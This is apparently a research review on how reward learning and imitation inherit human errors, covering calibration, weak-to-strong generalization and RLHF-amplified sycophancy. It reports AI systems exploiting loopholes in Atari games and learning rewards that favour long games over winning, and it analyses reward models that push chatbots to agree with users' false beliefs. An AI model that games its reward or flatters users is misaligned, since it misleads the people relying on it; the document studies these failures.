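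Shah and colleagues caution that high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. Someone who wants to reach a square three up and three to the right can start by going up or right. Even with the correct reward, a learner cannot predict which they will choose, but a flexible network may pick up the demonstrator's habits, such as going up first. Such a habit helps with prediction but is not evidence of what the demonstrator wants. These ties make the exact planner look worse than it is. They probably do not explain its whole deficit, since guessing between two equally good moves would be right half the time. They also do not explain how a learner could predict 72.4% of actions with a reward that was almost worthless.

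Tasks with known goals allow a better check than predicting actions. An auditor can leave some of them out of the calibration, have the learner infer their rewards without being told them, and compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Measuring how much true reward a system would lose by using the inferred reward also avoids the problem of ties, because the system loses nothing by choosing a different but equally good action.

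### People who are still learning

Calibration assumes that a person's errors stay the same between the known tasks and the unknown ones. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it hard to control. Ratings from their Lunar Lander players offer some support. Players rated their agreement that they had improved over time while playing without help at an average of only 3.08 on a seven-point scale. They gave an average of 6.42 for understanding how to complete the task, so the experimenters had good grounds for treating the goal as known. These ratings are the players' own impressions, not measurements of their beliefs about the game.

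Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the opposite case, in which errors fade while the learner is watching, as with the film service whose viewer is still discovering their tastes. After T films, the viewer's regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = T\,R(a^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)$$

where a* is the genre they would enjoy most and a_t is the genre they chose on occasion t. If regret per film shrinks towards zero, the service can find the viewer's favourite by guessing, each time, that their latest choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses exceeds the viewer's own regret by at most 1.

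But the service may learn nothing else. Suppose the viewer watches only thrillers from the first day. They would have no regret whether thrillers are the only films they enjoy or they enjoy every genre equally, so the service cannot tell which is true. The difference would matter if thrillers became unavailable.

A viewer who follows the Boltzmann formula reveals more, because they keep choosing every genre now and then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer's estimates of their own enjoyment approach the truth. The service can then treat the whole history as if the viewer had known their tastes from the start. With two genres, it infers

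$$R(\text{thriller}) - R(\text{comedy}) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\text{thrillers watched}}{\text{comedies watched}}$$

Suppose the viewer enjoys thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, but chooses at random for the first 20 films before discovering this. With β at 1, they will watch about 68 thrillers in their first 100 films, and the service will infer a difference of 0.78. After 1,000 films it will infer 0.98, because the 20 random choices are a much smaller share of the record.

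More data helps here only because the viewer, unlike the original commuter, ends up with the right beliefs. The timing of calibration also matters because errors can fade. If the learner measures someone's errors during their first week in a job and uses those measurements a year later, it may correct for mistakes the person no longer makes.

### When errors carry over to other tasks

Correcting for an error a person does not make can do as much damage as ignoring one they do make. Suppose the commuter listens to a traffic report at weekends and knows that the fast road is open. They take the coast road because it is worth 3.2 units to them, but the calibrated learner still infers a value of 0.8. A system using that reward would take the fast road, against their wishes.

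Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people have the same bias across many tasks "very strong", since people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. They tested their algorithms only on simulated demonstrators, who had the same bias in every grid. The human players in Reddy and colleagues' experiment all played one game, whose nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. Neither experiment shows how far a real person's errors carry over from one kind of task to another.

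The economics paper *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with lotteries. Participants said how much sets of 100 boxes were worth to them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and ten were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box chosen at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. People may reasonably differ over what the lottery is worth, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

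Relative to the average payout, participants overvalued small chances of winning $25 and undervalued large ones, and they did much the same in the mirrors, where the boxes paid a guaranteed amount. This pattern and its reverse for losses were together about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from the average payout with lotteries (correlation 0.68). Oprea concludes that much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk is error caused by the difficulty of valuing the boxes. If so, a learner could use the mirrors to measure the error and remove it from a reward inferred from lotteries.

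Critics objected that 75% of the participants had answered at least one training question wrongly and may have thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly or nearly so. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the errors still appeared in this group's average, and that the correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained. Oprea added that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that participants made fewer mistakes as they went through them.

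In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) investigated the confusion directly in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid $30 with some probability. In the riskless version, the lottery was replaced by a guaranteed amount that they had to calculate. In half of the tasks, the fixed sum was larger than the other option's average or guaranteed payout, so someone who cared only about the average payout and calculated correctly would choose the fixed sum about 50% of the time.

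| Condition | Chose the fixed sum over a lottery | Chose the fixed sum in the riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose without describing the options first | 76% | 64% |
| Participants first described what each option could pay | 74% | 55% |
| Display like Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same display, with reminders that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |

Making it clearer that the riskless tasks carried no risk removed most of the apparent caution in them but left caution about lotteries almost unchanged. Participants who described a riskless task as risky chose the fixed sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. Many participants had apparently brought their ordinary attitude to risk into a task without risk. A learner calibrated on the first row of the table would have treated much of that attitude as an error and removed from the reward something people may well want.

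This does not settle whether caution about lotteries is itself a mistake. Clearer instructions may also remove a difficulty that causes real errors with lotteries, and Bernheim and colleagues warn that a riskless task can be too transparent to serve as a comparison. People can also understand a task and still make mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues found that about a quarter of all wrong choices came from people who had described a riskless task correctly but still chose the smaller amount.

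A participant's errors in one version were also only weakly correlated with their errors in the other, at 0.15 when they chose without first describing the options and 0.08 when they described them first. These figures are not directly comparable with Oprea's 0.68, because they relate single choices, which are noisier than averages over a dozen valuations. But the drop from 0.15 to 0.08 suggests that some of the correlation came from confusion about the task.

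An auditor who relies on known-goal tasks should therefore ask people what they think each task involves before interpreting their mistakes. The same applies to raters whose work includes questions with known answers. The auditor can also test whether errors carry over by measuring them on one kind of known-goal task and checking whether they help recover the known reward in another. If the errors measured on the commuter's parcel deliveries do not help recover the reward on paid trips with passengers, the auditor has little reason to apply them to weekend drives.

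## Which errors survive imitation of many fallible demonstrators

Learning a reward from many people, instead of measuring one person's errors, cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person. An error survives when most of the people who supply evidence about a situation make the same mistake in it.

### When a majority corrects its members

Suppose nine demonstrators answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each is right about 70% of them. If their errors are independent, so that one person's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, the majority is right with probability

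$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j}\, 0.7^{\,j}\, 0.3^{\,9-j} \approx 0.90$$

If nine people err independently and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, so voting makes poor judges less accurate as a group than individually. If each is right 70% of the time but all nine make exactly the same errors, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding more people who make those errors doesn't improve it.

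Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose all nine share misconceptions about 20% of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, where each is right 87.5% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Shared misconceptions cause two-thirds of each person's mistakes and 99% of the majority's. Adding more people cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

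A program that merely copies the nine people gives each answer as often as they do, instead of always choosing the majority's answer, so it is right 70% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect copy of an evenly weighted group can never beat the group's best member, because its average score is the average of theirs. To do better, a program must favour the most common answer. Engineers can arrange this by lowering the sampling temperature τ, which usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If the sources give an answer 70% of the time, the program gives it 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and almost 99% at 0.2.

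Lowering the temperature strengthens common errors in the same way. At a temperature τ of 0.5, a copy of the original commuter would take the slow road on 94% of days instead of 80%. An optimisation strength of 2 gives the same result, because 1/τ has the same effect. Maximising a learned reward therefore also works like a majority vote. If six of nine people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward that is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's, and a system that maximises this reward chooses A every time.

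### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested how sampling temperature affects the play of chess models. They trained the models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given written lists of moves, without a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

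At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the below-1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at different moments. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Many of the other moves were probably nearly as good, but voting among weak players clearly did not produce strong play.

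The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not diverse enough. In common positions, these players chose from a narrower range of moves than weaker players did. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does. If this explanation is right, players rated 1500 share most of their remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly, because they measured the variety of moves rather than how often players made the same mistake.

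### Shared misconceptions and uneven knowledge

When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer in a group can be right even if most members are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. Each of the 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. The model still completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of 0. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were spread across many different false beliefs.

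If those 80 had shared one misconception, the truth would have lost the vote. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can escape this problem if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each expert knew some topics better than others, and wrote down a fact with probability

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

where s is the expert's accuracy on that topic and α measures how far experts keep to what they know. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose with α.

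A small departure from this restraint can reverse the result. Suppose 10 people are right about a topic 90% of the time, and 90 others are right 5% of the time and otherwise share one misconception. With α at 1, the 10 knowledgeable people write about 9 statements on each fact and the 90 others write 4.5, so most statements are true. With α at 0.8, the knowledgeable people write 9.2 and the others 21.6, so statements of the misconception outnumber true ones by more than two to one. The false beliefs in the experiment were random substitutions, and real misconceptions are probably more widely shared.

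This matters for reward models because developers often decide which comparisons a rater sees. A rater who must answer every question cannot leave unfamiliar topics to others. Letting raters skip questions restores some of that choice, but only if they recognize when they know too little to judge.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A learner could also give more weight to better demonstrators. Often nobody has recorded who is skilled, but the data show who gave which demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from this information alone. They assume that there is one best policy π\*, and that demonstrator i, in state s, follows it with some random choices mixed in:

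$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here |A| is the number of actions and ρ is the demonstrator's skill, from 0 for random choices to 1 for perfect ones. The method finds the policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable.

In a simulated task of avoiding obstacles, one demonstrator acted well 99% of the time and nine acted almost at random. Beliaev and colleagues' method earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for ordinary imitation. The gain was smaller with demonstrations from six people steering a robot arm. Across seven mixtures of better and worse operators, the method's average success rate was 66%, against 62% for the best standard method, and the two tied at 78% on the full data set. In chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players in the correct order without being given their ratings.

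The method identifies who deviates from the policy that best explains everyone's actions, and it treats every deviation as random. Suppose nine commuters take the slow road on 95% of days because of a false rumour about closures, and a tenth, who knows better, takes the fast road on 95% of days. The best-fitting policy takes the slow road. The formula doesn't allow for anyone taking the fast road more often than they would by choosing at random, so the method gives the tenth commuter a skill of zero. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of error is simple and suggest exploring others. An auditor can check the skill estimates by asking the people with the highest and lowest scores some questions with known answers.

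### Learning a reward from ranked failures

Ranking the demonstrations can reveal mistakes that imitation would copy. If a student driver stalls the car in every demonstration, but less often in the better ones, an algorithm given the ranking can infer that stalling is bad and aim to avoid it entirely.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called T-REX. It takes pairs of short clips from ranked demonstrations, adds up the predicted reward in each clip, and fits the reward by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals. It then trains a new policy on the learned reward. In most of the paper's tests, the demonstrators were partly trained programs and the rankings came from the true score.

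Rankings are laborious to collect, so Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) generate them automatically in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, makes it act at random some fraction of the time, and ranks runs with less randomness higher. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari video games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks. The table shows some of the scores, each the best average from three training runs. The two methods learned from different demonstrations.

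| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

A high score does not show that the learned reward is right. In Q\*bert, the reward learned by T-REX tracked the true score poorly, but the program trained on it found a repeatable trick that was not in any demonstration. The program trained with D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. In Pong, the reward learned by T-REX favoured long games over winning.

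Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that a system is certain to beat the demonstrations if

$$J(\text{best policy}) - J(\text{demonstrations}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is average discounted true reward, ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the system's behaviour is from the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of only 0.01 per state adds 2 units to the right-hand side. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, but the guarantee depends on an error that cannot be measured without the true reward.

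Both methods can absorb an error unless it is more common in lower-ranked demonstrations. Rankings give T-REX no evidence against a mistake that is equally common in good and bad demonstrations. D-REX may even reward a systematic mistake, because added noise makes it rarer. A copy of the original commuter takes the slow road on 80% of days, on 65% when half its choices are random, and on 50% when all of them are. Since D-REX ranks the least noisy runs highest, it infers that the slow road is better. This commuter violates D-REX's assumption that the demonstrator outperforms random choice, but a demonstrator who is competent overall may still do worse than chance at one junction. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also argues that performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases, and presents a method that infers differing levels of expertise without rankings.

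Human rankings also contain errors. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues collected six judgments on each pair of demonstrations from online workers and used the most common one. After this vote, and after discarding ties and pairs on which most workers were unsure, the rankings were only 63% to 88% accurate. With these labels, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated random errors in about 15% of pairs. The workers' errors may have been less random, since many remained after the vote.

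### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A learner may also correct errors because it already knows something its teacher does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. They trained the teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the student on those labels, errors included. They also trained a copy of the student on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

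$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

Student models trained on a weaker teacher model's labels almost always outperformed the teacher. On 22 language tasks, a student of GPT-4's size with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's own performance when trained on correct labels. On comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap, and almost never more than 20%, so reward models kept most of the loss that came from a weaker teacher.

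Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with the teacher more than the teacher agreed with the truth, so they must have copied some of its errors. If a teacher is right on 60% of items and the student agrees with it on 75%, they must share mistakes on at least 15% of items, which is 37.5% (15/40) of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors. An extra training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers reduced the copying further. With the smallest teacher and largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

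Students also copied more as training went on. On the reward-model comparisons, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points, and by 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

Later theory has found similar behaviour in simpler models. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network that learns from a simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can undo the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and also concludes that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck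 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as one of several explanations for students outperforming their teachers. Others are that the student can represent more than the teacher and that its training penalises complexity more heavily.

Errors are also harder to overcome when the student can predict them. When Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, students overcame the random errors much more easily. They warn that human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small language model, because large models learn a great deal about human behaviour from text. A widespread misconception is likely to appear in that text, so a reward model may have learned the raters' mistake before it is trained on any labels. The same text also contains human-level answers to similar tasks, which may partly explain the students'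 success.

### Counting the errors a learner copies

These experiments suggest a test for copied errors. It requires questions with known answers that the learner did not see in training, and the teacher's answers to the same questions. The teacher may be a weaker model, a demonstrator or a pool of raters. The auditor then calculates two rates:

- The copying rate is the share of the teacher's mistakes that the learner repeats.
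- The separate error rate is the share of questions the learner gets wrong where the teacher was right.

The learner never saw the teacher's answers to these questions, so it cannot have memorised them. If it repeats the teacher's mistakes, either it has learned a pattern behind them or the questions are difficult for both.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer the wrong one in 300. The table gives invented results for a reward model at three points in training.

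| Stage of training | Copying rate (300 pairs) | Separate error rate (700 pairs) | Agreement with raters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 45% | 14% | 74% | 77% |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 81% | 75% |
| Late | 75% | 6% | 88% | 73% |

The reward model is more accurate than the raters at every stage, but it becomes less accurate as training proceeds. An auditor who checked only its agreement with the raters would see steady improvement. The two error rates show that the model is making fewer errors of its own and reproducing more of the raters' errors.

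A copying rate above the separate error rate is not enough to show that the labels caused the errors, since raters tend to fail on hard questions and the learner may fail on the same ones. If a question has only two options and the raters choose the wrong one, any mistake by the learner matches theirs. A better comparison is an identical model trained on correct labels, like the one Burns and colleagues used to measure the gap. If that model gets 30% of the 300 pairs wrong, difficulty can account for 30 points of the copying rate, which leaves an excess of 15 points early in training and 45 points at the end. An auditor who cannot train a second model can use questions with several wrong answers, because a learner that fails independently will often choose a different wrong answer from the raters. This test is still imperfect, since some wrong answers are plausible enough that the learner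 and the raters would choose them independently.

The auditor can also have several raters judge each pair and separate the mistakes most of them make from those only one rater makes. The learner should repeat mainly the common mistakes if voting works as calculated. If it copies those often, adding more raters from the same pool will not help.

The precision of the copying rate depends on how many mistakes the raters made, not on the total number of questions. With 300 mistakes, a copying rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. With 30 mistakes, the margin is about 17.5 points, which is too wide to detect most changes during training.

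### When nobody knows the answers

The test cannot measure copying on questions without known answers. Disagreement between raters cannot replace it there, because it doesn't show how far their average score is from the correct one. Suppose one rater gives an answer 6 points and another gives it 8. If the answer deserves 7, their errors are −1 and +1 and cancel out. If it deserves 4, their errors are +2 and +4, and the average is 3 points too high. The raters disagree by 2 points in both cases.

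Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. They construct two worlds in which the teachers' answers, and every student trained on them, are identical. In one world the student should give the first teacher a weight of 5/8, and in the other 3/8. No amount of unlabelled data can determine which weight is right. Li and Cai also show that a teacher's accuracy does not reliably predict what a student will inherit, since a student copies only the errors it can represent. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

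A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. For m teachers, Li and Cai need to estimate at most m − 1 unknowns, however complicated the student is, and the expected loss from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels. Their theory covers squared error and linear students, and their experiments use synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to large reward models. Random sampling can also miss rare errors. If a shared mistake affects one question in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing it entirely.

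Questions with known answers may also be unrepresentative, because they are often easier and a large model may have learned the answers in earlier training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses finding out whether the strong model can already answer correctly when trying to improve on weak labels. A student model might avoid its raters' errors on school arithmetic but copy them on a legal question it cannot answer. Burns and colleagues saw a related failure in chess, where training on easy puzzles with correct solutions improved models' average performance but not their performance on hard puzzles.

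An auditor can sort the questions with known answers by difficulty and check whether the copying rate rises as they get harder. If it does, the rate on unanswerable questions is probably higher still. For a suspected bias, such as raters' preference for answers that agree with them, the auditor can choose questions on which the biased answer is known to be false. Neither approach covers matters of taste such as tone.

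## What raters' errors do to reward models

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers often have to judge claims they cannot check. If they tend to make the same mistake, a reward model can learn it, and a system trained on that reward model may then make the mistake more often than the raters did. Researchers have studied this most closely in sycophancy, where a system agrees with a user's false belief. For example, a user says they think muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the system tells them they are right. Such an answer could come from the raters, the reward model, or another part of training, and few experiments separate these causes.

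### Raters' leaning towards confident and agreeable answers

How confident an answer sounds can affect how many factual errors raters find in it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the answer sounded assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although they contained fewer by the researchers' count.

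If Hosking and colleagues' own count was right, the mistake must have been the crowdworkers', because this comparison involved no reward model. The researchers concede that their count was not strictly unbiased. They also found that crowdworkers' overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply tend to be more assertive. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals to answer, so a reward model trained on such scores would learn little about truth. It is less clear whether training on these scores makes a system more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways.

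The early evidence on agreement comes from comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then predicted the raters' choices with

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

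where φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. The effect was small. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

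Agreeing with a user who is right is not a mistake, but this analysis did not separate true beliefs from false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction for three datasets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

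| Users' claims | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement mainly where it was justified. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers to their own questions, this preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. It almost disappeared in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. Humans therefore have no general taste for flattery that every reward model must inherit. These results depend on the language model's grading, which matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

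A reward model could become sycophantic even if its raters rewarded only justified agreement. If most users' claims in the training data are true, the preferred responses will usually be those that agree with the user, and a reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones may learn to reward agreement with both. This shortcut would come from how the model learns, since the raters never favoured agreement with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a reward model on the comparisons.

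### From a bias in comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a bias among raters reaches a system's behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a question from a user with a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one can show how raters weigh the two. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the raters' bias is the average log-odds over all these pairs:

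$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

Suppose the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can represent any set of scores. Then the model will score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by exactly B on average. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, the gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5 units.

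A count of how often agreement wins can give the wrong sign. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so the reward model will on average score agreeing answers slightly lower. An auditor who has only the raters' overall percentage could therefore predict the wrong direction.

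Real raters' choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for these pairs, and every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. With a bias of 0.5, an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap is at least 0.28.

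Shapira and colleagues do not measure how real raters judge such pairs, but they suggest that raters may side with a user because agreement seems supportive or because they share the user's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that their ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters' do. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 fits this conjecture, but the three collections also differ in topics and instructions.

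### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Training a system on the learned reward then weights each of its answers by exp(k × reward), where k is the optimisation strength, as in the commuter example. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\nolimits_k(A=1) - \Pr\nolimits_0(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(A,\, e^{k r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{k r}\big]}$$

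The subscript 0 refers to the system before this training, and r is the learned reward. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average exp(k × r) than correcting ones. The same equation holds for any other behaviour that can be scored, such as the length of an answer.

Suppose 30% of a system's answers initially agree with a false belief, and each of these earns 0.5 more reward than any answer that corrects the belief. At an optimisation strength of 2, agreeing answers get a weight of exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and correcting answers a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 = 1.52. The covariance between an answer's weight and whether it agrees is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36. Dividing this by 1.52 gives an increase of 24 percentage points, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 54%.

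| Optimisation strength | Agreeing answers, starting from 30% | Agreeing answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 96% | 36% |

Raters who preferred agreement only 62% of the time could thus produce a system that agrees 96% of the time. The last column shows that the starting system matters, because the reward has little to amplify in a system that almost never endorses a falsehood, at least until the optimisation is strong.

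The optimisation strength, which Shapira and colleagues write as β, differs from the rationality parameter and has the opposite effect here. If the learner assumed a rationality parameter of 2 instead of 1, it would infer a smaller gap of 0.25 from the same comparisons, and an optimisation strength of 2 would then raise the share to only 41%. Developers set the optimisation strength after the reward is learned, and a higher value amplifies whatever gap the reward has.

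In the example, all agreeing answers earned the same reward. When rewards vary within each group, the gap between the groups' averages reliably predicts the direction of change only for weak optimisation. Suppose agreeing answers all earn 1 unit, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% are excellent and earn 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at a strength of 1 it becomes more common. At a strength of 2, the few excellent corrections gain so much probability that agreement becomes less common than at the start. Similarly, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers could make agreement more common even if corrections scored higher on average.

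The theory also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief keeps their share at 30%. To apply it, developers would need to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction.

### Experiments on reward models

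To test the link between reward and behaviour, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

They then had a different language model answer the same questions several times and kept the answer with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). Taking more samples, which optimises harder for reward, increased sycophancy on questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. Some of this follows from the method, since choosing answers by reward favours whichever kind gets higher reward. But the gaps in reward came from one model's answers and predicted how selection would change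 another's, so they were not specific to the first model's writing.

This experiment used existing reward models, so it does not show that raters caused the gaps. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging style rather than agreement. They produced the two groups of answers by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the supportive answers may have differed in tone or length. Counterfactual pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

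In an earlier study, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, generated persuasive sycophantic answers to each, and tested whether a reward model and human raters preferred these answers to corrections. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answers to short, unexplained corrections 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

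The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so some must have found the false answers convincing. This supports the view that the errors of Anthropic's reward model came from human raters. So does the fact that the model learned helpfulness from human judgements, although it learned harmlessness from an AI's. But people and reward models may fail on hard misconceptions for separate reasons, so similar failures do not show that the model learned its errors from the raters.

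Sharma and colleagues also measured how often the Claude 2 reward model would select sycophantic answers. They instructed a language model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would still have selected sycophantic answers for about 25% of the misconceptions, because none of the answers to those were truthful. The reward model's scores account for the 50-point difference, whatever the origin of those scores.

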